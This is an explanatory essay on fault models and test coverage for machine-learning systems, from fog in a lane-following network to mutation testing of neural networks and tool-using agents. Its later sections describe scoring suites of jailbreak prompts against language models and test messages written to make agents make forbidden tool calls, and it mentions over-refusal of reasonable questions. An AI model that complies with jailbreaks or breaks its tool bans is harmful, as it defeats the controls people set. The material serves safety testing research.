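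It is also unclear whether the language model helped, because the researchers leave a comparison with randomly generated scenarios to future work. The worst scenario belongs to a group labelled "slight" fog, so the labels are a poor guide to the damage, and random descriptions and strengths might have done as well. Pasandideh and Rettberg describe LOFT, a system that injects faults into simulated self-driving software and found over 90% more critical faults than random injection. But LOFT combines a language model with a search program, so this result does not show how much the language model contributed.

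### Is fog a fault?

In the fog, the camera accurately records what is in front of it, the chip computes correctly and the software runs as written, but the network still gives the wrong position. Because nothing has broken, the failure falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

According to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a system that has to perceive its surroundings can be dangerous even when it is free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. The standard attributes this danger to a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, and a triggering condition, which is the circumstance that exposes the weakness. For example, fog could expose a network's inability to find a lane in a low-contrast image.

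These two parts closely resemble a dormant fault and its activation. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it. The lane follower does not deviate from its intended function in the fog, because the only detailed description of that function is what the network learned from the training images.

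In ISO's terms, then, fog is a trigger rather than a fault, and the defect is in the network. The distinction affects how one counts coverage. Fog, dust and overexposure all reduce an image's contrast, so tests with all three may expose the same weakness. A suite of 460 scenarios has 460 triggers but may reveal far fewer different weaknesses.

ISO 21448 lists injecting potential triggering conditions as one of its test methods. The lane-following study is an example of this method, although its title calls the scenarios faults.

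### Five assumptions

A fault model for a chip depends on five assumptions that engineers rarely need to state: they can list the faults, a specification determines what counts as a failure, each fault has a location, faults occur at known rates, and the model remains valid after the system changes. All five hold less well for the lane-following network, though to different degrees.

Engineers can derive a list of stuck-at faults from a chip's circuit design. Software faults are harder to list completely, since the 12 most frequent bug types cover only about half of the bugs in the programs they came from. But a developer who finds a bug can point to the faulty lines and add their type to the list. The number of images that could reach the lane follower is finite but has more than 360,000 digits, and no design document sorts the images into kinds. The 10,000 descriptions from GPT-OSS are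 an attempt to sort them, but there is no way to tell which kinds are missing.

Specifications are a problem for machine learning in general. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published technical report TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report explains that the choice of training data replaces a written specification of how the system should behave. In its example, engineers specifying a system that must detect all pedestrians on the road would have to define every possible pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair.

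Every image the lane follower is tested on has a label for the correct lane position, which partly substitutes for a specification. But the labels don't include a threshold for dangerous errors. In the worst fog, the network is right 31% of the time with a tolerance of 0.10 and 66% with a tolerance of 0.20, and the researchers derive neither tolerance from a safety requirement. If the fog hides the lane completely, the robot should stop, so no pair of coordinates is a good answer.

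A requirement for the whole robot, such as staying on the track, is much easier to state and check. The study did not test such a requirement, because it scored each image separately and the network's errors did not affect where the robot went next. On a real track, errors that alternate between left and right might cancel out, while smaller errors that are all to the left could steer the robot off the track.

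The third assumption, that a fault has a location, holds for the network as a whole but not inside it. Engineers can't identify the weights that cause trouble in fog and repair only those. They can add foggy images to the training data, but TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against other risks, so the network might improve in fog but get worse at night. Engineers can still treat the whole network as a component that sometimes gives wrong answers and design the rest of the system to tolerate them.

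Running two copies of the same network in lockstep would not help with this kind of failure, because both make the same mistake in the same fog. TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different training data, different sensors or separate development teams.

Testers can estimate some failure rates. Weather records show how often fog occurs, and testers can measure how the network performs in it. If a car spends 2% of its driving time in fog and loses the lane once an hour in those conditions, fog causes one failure per 50 hours of driving. This calculation works only for conditions that someone has listed, so it can't be used to estimate the second factor in Powell's decomposition, the probability that the assumptions hold. Failures in different cars are also less independent than chip failures, because fog on a stretch of motorway affects every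 car there, and those with the same network may all fail at once.

The last assumption concerns change. A new version of a chip needs new tests, but stuck-at faults remain a useful description of what can go wrong. Similarly, fog is still worth testing after engineers retrain a network, but the old results are no longer valid because training can change any of the weights. If 299 clean runs supported a claim of 99% coverage for the old network, the new one needs another 299 clean runs to support the same claim. After a software patch, by contrast, engineers can often work out which parts of the program it affects and repeat only the relevant tests. A network's test results can also become outdated without retraining, because the roads and the weather change.

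Engineers also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is true of a lane follower but not of every language model.

### Faults in the chip still fit

The old fault model still works for the hardware that runs the network. AI chips fail randomly, as other chips do, and TR 5469 refers engineers to the existing semiconductor fault models in ISO 26262. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so if the robot stores each as a 32-bit number, about 360 million single bits could flip. These possible faults are finite in number, each has a location, and chipmakers can estimate their rates.

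Engineers can also use comparison with a golden run as an oracle for these faults. The comparison shows whether the chip carried out the network's calculations correctly, even if engineers don't know whether the network's answer was right. In the fog, the golden run contains the wrong answer, so the comparison would show no problem.

According to research cited in TR 5469, deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to temporary hardware errors such as flipped bits. The report suggests injecting faults into individual weights to find the vulnerable parts of a network. A manufacturer could therefore measure high coverage for the chip and still have a car that cannot drive in fog.

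TR 5469 similarly divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One system may contain more than one class. For example, the ordinary program libraries that carry out a network's calculations can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

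### What the standards use instead of a fault list

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The aim is to make the known scenarios safe and find unknown hazardous ones. In the process described by *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), engineers specify the function and the conditions in which it may operate, identify weaknesses and triggers, and estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, they change the system. Otherwise they test the known scenarios, explore for unknown ones and evaluate the remaining risk. After release, they keep collecting evidence from the road and feed new problems back into the process.

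The target is a level of risk rather than a percentage of listed faults. A 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* calls this target an acceptance criterion and gives the example of one accident per a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The draft also allows for weaknesses that are still unknown at a given point in a system's life. *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD*, by the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, describes the goal as a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios. An incomplete list of faults is therefore acceptable if engineers can show that the missing faults add little risk.

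This is hard to show because it takes so much driving. To support a criterion of one accident per million kilometres at 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need to drive about three million kilometres without an accident. For rarer accidents, the distance can reach billions of kilometres. Finding and fixing hazardous scenarios one by one is supposed to reduce the amount of driving, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this may be too expensive if there are very many rare triggers.

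Suppose a car initially meets an unknown hazardous condition once per 100,000 kilometres on average, all the conditions are equally common, and engineers fix each one after it first appears. If there are ten conditions, each appears about once per million kilometres, and after five million kilometres the engineers will have found about 99% of them. If there are 10,000 conditions, each appears about once per billion kilometres. The same amount of driving will reveal about 50 of them, and fixing those will remove only 0.5% of the risk.

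In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, for AI in cars. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but does not need to perceive the car's surroundings.

ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. Each project must instead build an assurance argument, a reasoned case that its AI is safe, supported by evidence such as test results. To deal with change, the document requires engineers to re-evaluate this argument during operation, and it has a section on retraining, revalidating and reapproving a system. ISO marked the document for revision in February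 2026.

Developers can include a coverage figure from generated tests in an assurance argument, but they have to explain why the figure matters. For the lane follower, a manufacturer would have to argue that the 460 scenarios resemble the robot's operating conditions and that errors within the chosen tolerance are harmless. The lane-following study includes neither argument, although a small robot on a track hardly needs them.

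TR 5469 treats completeness more traditionally, as a matter of whether the test data contain every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis and cover the reasonable variations of each. It still recommends fault models, including for training data and the learning process. Applying such a model to every element of a system ensures "completeness with respect to the fault model abstraction level". If a team's fault model contained only camera defects, its analysis could therefore be complete in this sense without including fog.

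The report also suggests supervising the network with a conventional safety function, such as a simple routine that stops the robot whenever the contrast of the camera image falls below a limit. Engineers can specify and test such a routine in the usual way. But to calculate its diagnostic coverage, they would need to know what share of the network's failures happen in low-contrast images, which again requires a list of failures and their rates.

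ISO and the IEC are preparing the TS 22440 series to succeed TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements and will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. The last category could include test generators like GPT-OSS in the lane-following study. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

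### Estimating what has not appeared yet

None of these documents can supply what is missing from a list, but statisticians can estimate how much is missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies their method to machine learning and traces it to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, though the method is also named after Alan Turing. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

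Suppose a tester runs 500 generated tests and sorts the failures into types. Some types appear many times, and 40 appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next test will show a new type is:

P(new type) ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of tests) = 40/500 = 8%

This is because 40 of the 500 tests each showed a type that none of the other 499 did, so each of those 40 would have shown a new type even if it had come last. The next test should therefore show a new type about as often, or about 40 times in 500.

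The algebra gives nearly the same result. A type that appears with probability p in each test is still unseen after n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the next test reveals a new type is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all types. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs from the chance of a new type only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, and that factor is close to 1 for rare types. The tester can therefore estimate the chance of a new type without knowing how many types exist or how likely each one is.

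If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, the estimate's 95% range would be roughly 5% to 11%. The 8% is a probability, not a count of missing types. It could come from 80 types that each appear in 0.1% of tests or from 800 that each appear in 0.01%, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the missing types are.

As with fault-space coverage, the estimate depends on how finely the tester divides failures into types. It is highest when every failure is treated as its own type, since each type then appears only once, and it is zero when all the failures go into one type called "bad visibility".

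The tests must also be independent draws from the same source. Testers who use a language model often violate this by instructing it not to repeat itself or by deleting duplicates afterwards. Both practices make more types appear exactly once, which raises the estimate. A tester who wants to use the formula has to sample with the same prompt each time and keep the repeats.

Even with perfect sampling, the 8% applies only to scenarios from the generator. A generator might produce fog, rain and glare tests in equal proportions and never produce a snow test. After 500 tests, each of the three failure types would probably have appeared more than 100 times. No type would have appeared only once, so the estimate would be zero and the testing would look finished. But if snow causes 15% of failures on the road, the next failure there has a 15% chance of being a new type. More tests from the same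 generator would not reveal this, nor would reweighting the results by road frequencies, because there are no snow tests to reweight.

The estimate can also err in the other direction. A generator that tends toward unusual scenarios might still produce new types after thousands of tests, even though most of those types would never occur on the road.

An estimate of the failure types not yet seen on the road has to come from failures recorded on the road. If 500 randomly sampled incidents from a fleet of cars include 40 types that occurred only once, about 8% of future incidents should be of new types. This estimate holds while the network and the driving conditions stay the same, so the count has to start again after retraining. It also depends on a fair sample of incidents, but drivers may report a sudden swerve more often than a slow drift towards the kerb.

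*Blind-Spot Mass* extends the method from conditions that never appear in the data to those that appear too rarely for the system to handle reliably. Engineers choose the minimum number of examples. With a minimum of ten, a tunnel that appears in only three images would still count as a blind spot. The result can help engineers decide when a system should decline to answer.

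## Scoring test sets for neural networks by seeded faults and by internal activity

The Good–Turing estimate is calculated by counting failures. When a network labels 99% of its test images correctly, there are few failures to count, and its developers can't tell whether the network is good or the images are easy. Without a list of the network's real faults, researchers can still grade the images by planting faults in the network and checking whether the images reveal them, or by measuring how much of the network's internal activity the images trigger.

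### From altered networks to faulty training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapts mutation testing, which plants faults to score tests, to neural networks. Eight of its operators damage a trained network directly, for example by shuffling some of its weights or silencing a neuron. Eight more change the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling images or removing a layer, so a new network must be trained. Damaging a trained network is much quicker, but programmers rarely make mistakes of that kind. Ma and colleagues write that they intended the operators only to measure the quality of the test data, not to simulate human faults.

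DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, injects faults based on real ones, as G-SWFIT does for ordinary software. Its 24 operators are drawn from studies of forum posts, GitHub issues and interviews with experts. Each operator introduces one mistake before training begins, such as deleting part of the data, setting the learning rate too low or choosing the wrong loss function (the formula that measures the network's error during training).

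### Why detecting a mutant needs a statistical test

A network starts training with random weights and usually sees the images in random order, so running the same program twice gives two different networks. If the original program produces networks with an average accuracy of 98.6% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a mutant's score of 98.5% may be lower only by chance.

By default, DeepCrime deals with this by training the original and the mutant 20 times each and comparing the two sets of accuracies (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, *DEEPMETIS*, 2021). It counts the mutant as killed only if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and its size is not negligible. In the example, a mutant that averages 98.5% over its 20 runs would survive, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, while one that averages 98.3% would be killed.

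Many operators also have a setting for the severity of the mistake, and DeepCrime searches for the mildest setting that the test set can detect. For deleted training data, it starts by deleting 99%. If the test set detects that, it tries 49.5%, and it keeps halving the range. The score compares the result with what the training data can detect, on the assumption that a network is most sensitive to the images it learned from:

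mutation score = settings detected by both the test set and the training set / settings detected by the training set

In an example from Riccio and colleagues, the training set reveals any deletion of 10% or more, while the test set reveals only deletions of 25% or more. The score for this operator is (99 − 25) / (99 − 10) = 83%. The overall score averages the scores of all operators, so every kind of mistake counts equally. A fault that even the training images can't reveal doesn't affect the score.

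Riccio and colleagues used surviving mutants to guide a program that generates new test images. The new images increased the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. To imitate an unknown fault, they also left one mutant out while generating images, and the enlarged test sets detected it 82% of the time. Every mutant they left out came from DeepCrime's catalogue, so this result is only weak evidence about faults that the catalogue lacks.

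### Whether the scores predict fault detection

Several formulas are called mutation score, and they can give very different results for the same test set. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of four handwritten digits, 3, 5, 3 and 7. The original network classifies all four correctly, one mutant misclassifies the first two, and another misclassifies all four. If one misclassified image kills a mutant, the score is 100%. Ma and colleagues found that large test sets kill mutants too easily under that rule, so they count the digit classes in which each mutant makes an error, which gives (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 25%. Another formula averages the share of mutants that each image kills, which gives 75%.

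To check whether such scores predict fault detection, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues had to define a fault. They sorted the images that a network misclassifies into groups with similar features and counted each group as one fault, assuming that the errors in a group have the same cause. A test set that contains images from 20 of 50 groups detects 40% of the faults.

The researchers tested seven networks on six image datasets, using mutants made by altering trained networks. Mutation scores and fault detection were strongly related, but the shape of the relationship varied widely between networks, so a test set scoring 60% could detect most of one network's faults but only a few of another's. To account for this, they drew many subsets from each network's training data, measured both quantities on each subset, and fitted a curve for that network. The resulting predictions were typically off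 by 9 percentage points, compared with 17 and 18 for the two best coverage measures they tried.

Differences in subset size may explain part of the relationship, though, because larger subsets tend to kill more mutants and contain images from more groups. The curve is also valid only if the test images resemble the training images, which they would not on a robot's first drive in fog.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose altered networks because retraining takes a long time. On a small digit-reading network, their analysis took 49 minutes with altered networks and 123 hours with DeepCrime. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs no mutants. The last layer of an image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The measure is the average distance between the test images and the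 centre of their class, which is the average position of that class's training images. Across 129 mutants trained with planted mistakes, its correlation with the mutation score was 0.87, compared with 0.25 for an older measure of how much test images differ from training images.

This result concerns mutation scores, not real faults, and the choice of images may have helped produce it. Besides ordinary test images, Vekariya and colleagues used altered images that they chose because the network misclassified them. For handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.6% on the ordinary images and below 4% on the altered ones. A misclassified image tends to lie far from the centre of its true class. Mutants are also more likely to give a different answer for it, and the study bases its mutation score on such differences. Both measures could therefore rise together even if neither were a good guide to finding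 faults.

### How real the real faults are

Retraining is only worth its cost if the mutants are more realistic. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked this on 86 real bugs with known fixes. They planted faults in the fixed versions, using DeepCrime and a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained networks. They then measured how often each test input exposed the mutant and how often it exposed the real bug. An invented example with three images shows their two measures:

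| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposing the mutant | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chance of exposing the real bug | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The smaller values in each column add up to 1.0 and the larger ones to 2.2. Coupling strength is 1.0 divided by the mutant's total of 1.2, or 83%, so tests that catch the mutant mostly catch the bug too. Overlap is lower, at 1.0 divided by 2.2, or 45%, because the mutant does not reproduce the failure on the third image.

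Faults planted before training had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs and the highest overlap for 64, with ties counted in their favour. But their overlap was low, with a median between about 15% and 25% for each DeepCrime operator, while most of the coupling medians were above 50%. High coupling can also be misleading, because any mutant will have a coupling of 100% if the bug makes the network get every input wrong.

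Altered networks are therefore less realistic, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues could still use them to predict fault detection. These results are compatible because a mutant can be useful without being realistic. The two groups also define faults differently: Ahmed and colleagues mean a mistake in the training code or data, while Abbasishahkoo and colleagues mean a group of misclassified images.

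Many of the "real" bugs in such studies are doubtful. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) compared 305 bugs from five published collections with the forum posts and code repositories they came from. The faulty code, the fix and the training data had to match the source, and the data had to be realistic. Only 47 bugs (15.4%) met all these conditions. In one rejected case, a forum user's network predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. The collection's version trained the network on the list of right answers shown in the post, split into eight columns, instead of on the user's data file.

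Ahmed and colleagues took 67 of their 86 bugs from three of these collections. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 142 bugs from the same three collections and found that 42 met all the conditions. Ahmed and colleagues made their own selection, so the share of their 67 bugs that meets the conditions could be higher or lower.

DeepCrime's operators, alone or in combination, could reproduce 62 of the 305 bugs (20%), which is a rough estimate of the catalogue's assumption coverage. Almost half of the 305 come from a collection of mismatched array sizes, a type of bug the catalogue does not include. Without that collection and another written for a framework that DeepCrime doesn't support, the figure is 43%.

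Both percentages describe bugs that developers noticed, and 84% of those bugs came from the forum Stack Overflow. A developer will ask for help with a network that learns nothing, but may not notice that a network fails only in fog. The collections therefore probably contain too few of the faults that get past testing, which Natella considers the representative ones.

A bug may have more than one correct description. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, found alternative repairs that worked as well as the known ones. When they accepted these alternatives as correct, the best conventional tool's average recall in locating faults rose from 31% to 61%.

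### Counting active neurons

Retraining a large language model 20 times for every mutant would take far too much compute. Measures of internal activity avoid the retraining because they only require running the tests once.

Neuron coverage, which dates from 2017, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. If one image activates 60 of 100 neurons and a second image activates 20 others, coverage is 80%. The idea comes from code coverage, which is useful because a test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs. The analogy is weak because a network's mistakes usually come from many neurons acting together, each of which may have been active in earlier tests.

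Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite three studies that found no significant correlation between this kind of coverage and the number of misread images or faults in a test set. They point out that a few ordinary inputs can often produce a high score. Meaningless images also activate neurons, so they can raise coverage without testing anything useful.

### Coverage of harmful prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose a replacement for testing the safety of language models. The tests are harmful prompts, which a safe model should refuse. The researchers want a score that ignores harmless prompts and rephrasings of the same request, but rewards successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to comply. The method has three steps:

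1. Run a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the activity in its middle layers as a long list of numbers for each prompt.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions along which these lists vary most.
3. Calculate the position of each test prompt along each direction.

The position of prompt x along direction j is:

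f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the activity that the prompt causes, μ is the average activity for the calibration set, and v_j is the direction. Six criteria turn these positions into coverage scores, and two of them use 32 clusters of similar calibration prompts.

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which some prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
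| Feature intensity coverage | Intervals, ten for each direction, that contain some prompt's score |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that are the nearest one for some prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters that are nearest to some prompt but more than 8 units away from it |

Suppose there are three directions and two prompts, with scores of (6, 3, −1) and (1, 2, 7). The suite covers the first and third directions, so its safety feature coverage is 2/3. Its pairwise coverage is 1/3, because the first prompt covers the first and second directions together and no prompt covers either of the other pairs.

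Wei and colleagues tested the method on three open models with about seven billion parameters each, all much weaker than today's leading models. They took prompts from SorryBench and the harmful part of ORBench. They started with a plain suite of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of prompts of different kinds. The table shows how much these additions raised the average of the six criteria and the average of five neuron-level criteria, including neuron coverage.

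| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: neuron-level | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rephrased prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron-level average rose most when the researchers added harmless prompts, which probably cover a wider range of subjects. Neuron coverage barely changed, because the plain suites already activated about 99% or more of the neurons. The rise came from the other four criteria, which measure things like which neurons are most active.

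RACC gave little credit for harmless prompts but was less successful at discounting rephrased ones. On ORBench, rephrased prompts received 61% as much credit as new prompts.

The difference matters when testers have to choose from a large pool of prompts. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues selected half of the SorryBench pool, in which half the prompts were rephrased or harmless. With RACC's first three criteria, 75% of the selected prompts were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-level criteria, which is fewer than random selection would give.

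RACC's preference for jailbreaks is less reliable. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on one model, Vicuna, while varying the settings of each criterion. At the default settings, new harmful prompts raised the score more than successful jailbreaks did in ten of the 12 comparisons (six criteria on two collections), although the researchers describe these results as confirming the preference for jailbreaks. Harmless prompts raised the score less than new harmful ones did in all 12.

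### Successful attacks and ordinary use

Rewarding successful jailbreaks mixes coverage and criticality, which Benkendorf and colleagues measure separately. It helps testers find weaknesses, but it does not make the test suite resemble what users do.

As in the factory example, the mixture of tests can distort the result. If a model complies with 20% of requests about weapons and very few others, a suite made up almost entirely of weapons prompts would produce a compliance rate of almost 20%, even if users hardly ever ask about weapons. RACC could still give this suite a high score if it includes a few prompts on other subjects, because one prompt is enough to cover a direction or a cluster.

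RACC also leaves out a failure that many users encounter, in which a model refuses a reasonable question. Only harmless prompts can reveal such refusals, which ORBench was built to study. Wei and colleagues classify harmless prompts as invalid, which is sensible for testing resistance to jailbreaks but would be wrong for testing the model as a whole.

### The calibration set as a fault list

RACC's directions come from the calibration set, so the choice of calibration prompts affects every score. Wei and colleagues tested this by dividing the ten kinds of harm in ORBench into five pairs and calibrating on one pair at a time. They then scored 100-prompt suites that each covered two kinds of harm. The average score was 10% lower for suites that shared one kind of harm with the calibration set than for suites that shared both, and 25% lower for suites that shared neither.

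The researchers take this as evidence that RACC measures specific safety concepts rather than reacting to anything unusual. It also means a good suite can score poorly because its subjects were missing from the calibration set. If the calibration prompts are about violence and fraud, a thorough suite about self-harm will probably score lower than an equally thorough one about violence. When the calibration set covered all ten kinds of harm, suites that covered all ten scored 52% higher than suites of the same size that covered two.

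The size of the calibration set also matters. Ten prompts can define at most nine directions, and with only ten, successful jailbreaks raised Vicuna's score on SorryBench by just 0.7%, less than rephrased prompts did. With 20 prompts, jailbreaks raised it by 4.6% and new harmful prompts by 3.7%. With the default of 100, the increases were 10.2% and 5.8%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the calibration set need not be large, though more prompts give better results.

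However, in the main experiment, which used the same model, collection and default settings, both kinds of prompt raised the score by 7.6%. Which prompts the researchers sample may therefore matter as much as how many they use for calibration.

The meaning of the directions is also uncertain. The calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so the directions show differences among harmful prompts, not between harmful and harmless ones. The directions may also partly reflect wording. Wei and colleagues interpret one as violence and another as sexual content, but both of their examples for violence ask how to make a weapon at home, and both for sexual content ask the model to explain a concept. The prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible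 pairs.

DeepCrime's catalogue restricts its score in a similar way. Suppose a lane-following network fails in fog because its training data contain no foggy images. Every mutant inherits this weakness, so the original network and the mutants may all fail on foggy test images, which would then kill few mutants. A test set without fog could therefore score 100%, and adding foggy images might not improve its score.

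## Faults injected into tool-using agents

Many companies now deploy language models as agents, which act through ordinary software. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an agentic system as a combination of language models, coordinating logic, tools, guardrails and networked services. Nobody can list the faults of the learned model at the core, but developers can list the parts around it: the tools each agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the other agents it can hand a conversation to. Each entry can be wrong in a few specific ways, much as each connection in a chip can be stuck at 0 or 1.

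*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) plants faults in the software surrounding the model and checks which test suites detect them. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents false tool results and records whether the agents rely on them. Both studies leave the model itself unchanged, unlike studies that train a known unwanted behaviour into it.

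### An airline help desk

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's running example comes from OpenAI's published sample code. A triage agent receives each passenger's message and passes it to one of two specialists. A question-answering agent looks up flight information with one tool, and a seat-booking agent changes seats with another. Each specialist may use only its own tool, and the triage agent may use neither. The workflow therefore has 13 elements to test: three agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden uses, and four handoffs (from the triage agent to each specialist and back).

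The researchers wrote fourteen operators, each making one kind of change to a workflow's definition. The right-hand columns show how many mutants the researchers produced for the airline and how many they ran across ten workflows.

| What changes | Operators | Airline | Ten workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove, redirect, reverse or add one | 11 | 292 |
| Tools | Remove or redirect an agent's access, rename a tool, make a tool fail | 10 | 345 |
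| Restrictions | Turn a ban into a permission, remove a ban, turn a permission into a ban | 10 | 315 |
| Agents | Remove one, swap two agents' instructions, delete an agent's instructions | 4 | 132 |

One airline mutant lacks the handoff from the triage agent to the question-answering agent. A passenger who asks about baggage is told that no such agent is available, so any test that needs this handoff will expose the fault. Another mutant allows the question-answering agent to change seats. The agent still answers baggage questions correctly and only sometimes uses the seat-changing tool, so a test has to include a request that could lead it to do so.

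### Which suites detect the faults

Each test is a message from an imaginary user. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three criteria to decide whether a test kills a mutant:

- **Coordination:** the agents use different tools, make different handoffs or run into different bans.
- **Outcome:** the agents refuse a task they used to complete, or the reverse, or they take different steps.
- **Safety:** an agent succeeds in using a tool that the original workflow forbids.

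Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the researchers ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A test kills the mutant if at least two of its three runs meet the criterion. The whole study took 29,601 runs.

They compared four suites, each with one test per selected element. The developer suite imitates quick checks before release and covers the agents within two handoffs of the start, and their tools. For each agent, the task suite has one test for reaching it and, if it has any tools, one test for one of them. The random suite covers a tenth of the elements, and the reference suite covers them all.

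| | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer suite | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task suite | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random suite | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Reference suite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Even the best ordinary suite missed 28% of the coordination changes and 44% of the mutants that led to forbidden tool calls. Its tests give agents tasks within their own roles and rarely create situations in which an agent might do another agent's job. However, the comparison favours the reference suite because it is the largest. It has 13 tests for the airline, while the task suite has five and the random suite about one. Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not compare suites of equal size, and they constructed the ordinary suites themselves instead of collecting tests from developers.

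### Why the reference suite scores 1.000

The denominator contains only mutants that at least one test from the full list can kill. The reference suite includes all those tests, so it would score 1.000 however many mutants it missed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge this and use the suite only as an upper bound. Under the coordination criterion, the rule excludes 101 of the 1,084 mutants. If those 101 counted as misses, the reference suite would score 0.907 and the developer suite 0.650. DeepCrime's score similarly leaves out faults that even the training images cannot reveal.

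The tests and most of the mutants also come from the same list of agents, tools, bans and handoffs. Eleven of the fourteen operators add, remove or change an entry on that list. The other three make a tool fail, swap two agents' instructions or delete an agent's instructions, all of which leave the list intact. By the coordination criterion, the reference suite killed 859 of the 910 mutants that altered the list (94%) but only 124 of the other 174 (71%). The gap narrows to 95% against 82% by the outcome criterion, which is better suited to failing tools. A suite built from the list is therefore weaker against faults that don't alter it, even ones the researchers thought of. No operator imitates an ambiguous instruction, so the score does not cover that fault.

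Ordinary suites did worst on mutants in which a ban was removed and no permission replaced it, catching only 19% to 28% of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say this change silently gives an agent more power, but elsewhere they write that the tool stays unusable, and none of these mutants produced a forbidden call. If the tool does stay unusable, the fault may be almost harmless. Turning a ban into a permission is more dangerous, and the developer suite caught 62% of those mutants by the outcome criterion.

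### How the tests were written

GPT-4.1 mini, a small model far behind today's best, wrote the test messages and acted as the agents. The mutation study does not include the messages, but an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), explains a method for writing them.

The model receives different instructions for each type of element. To test a permitted tool, it writes a request that needs the tool. To test a ban, it writes a request meant to make the agent break it. The request must not name the tool or the agent. A program then sends the request to the workflow and checks whether the intended event occurs. If it doesn't, the model receives the result and tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

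In one example, the message was supposed to make an assistant hand the user over to a Spanish-speaking colleague. The first three attempts failed because the assistant answered the user itself. The fourth was a request for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed the user over.

The messages triggered the intended event within five attempts for 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handoffs. They got the agent to try a forbidden call for only 23 of 248 bans, and for none of the airline's four. A suite with a test for every element may therefore never exercise many of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count an element as covered only when the event appears in the record of the run.

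Rewriting messages until they work also makes them depend on one model. A new model might answer the Spanish request itself, and the test would then no longer exercise the handoff, even though nobody had changed the workflow.

### Three runs or a hundred

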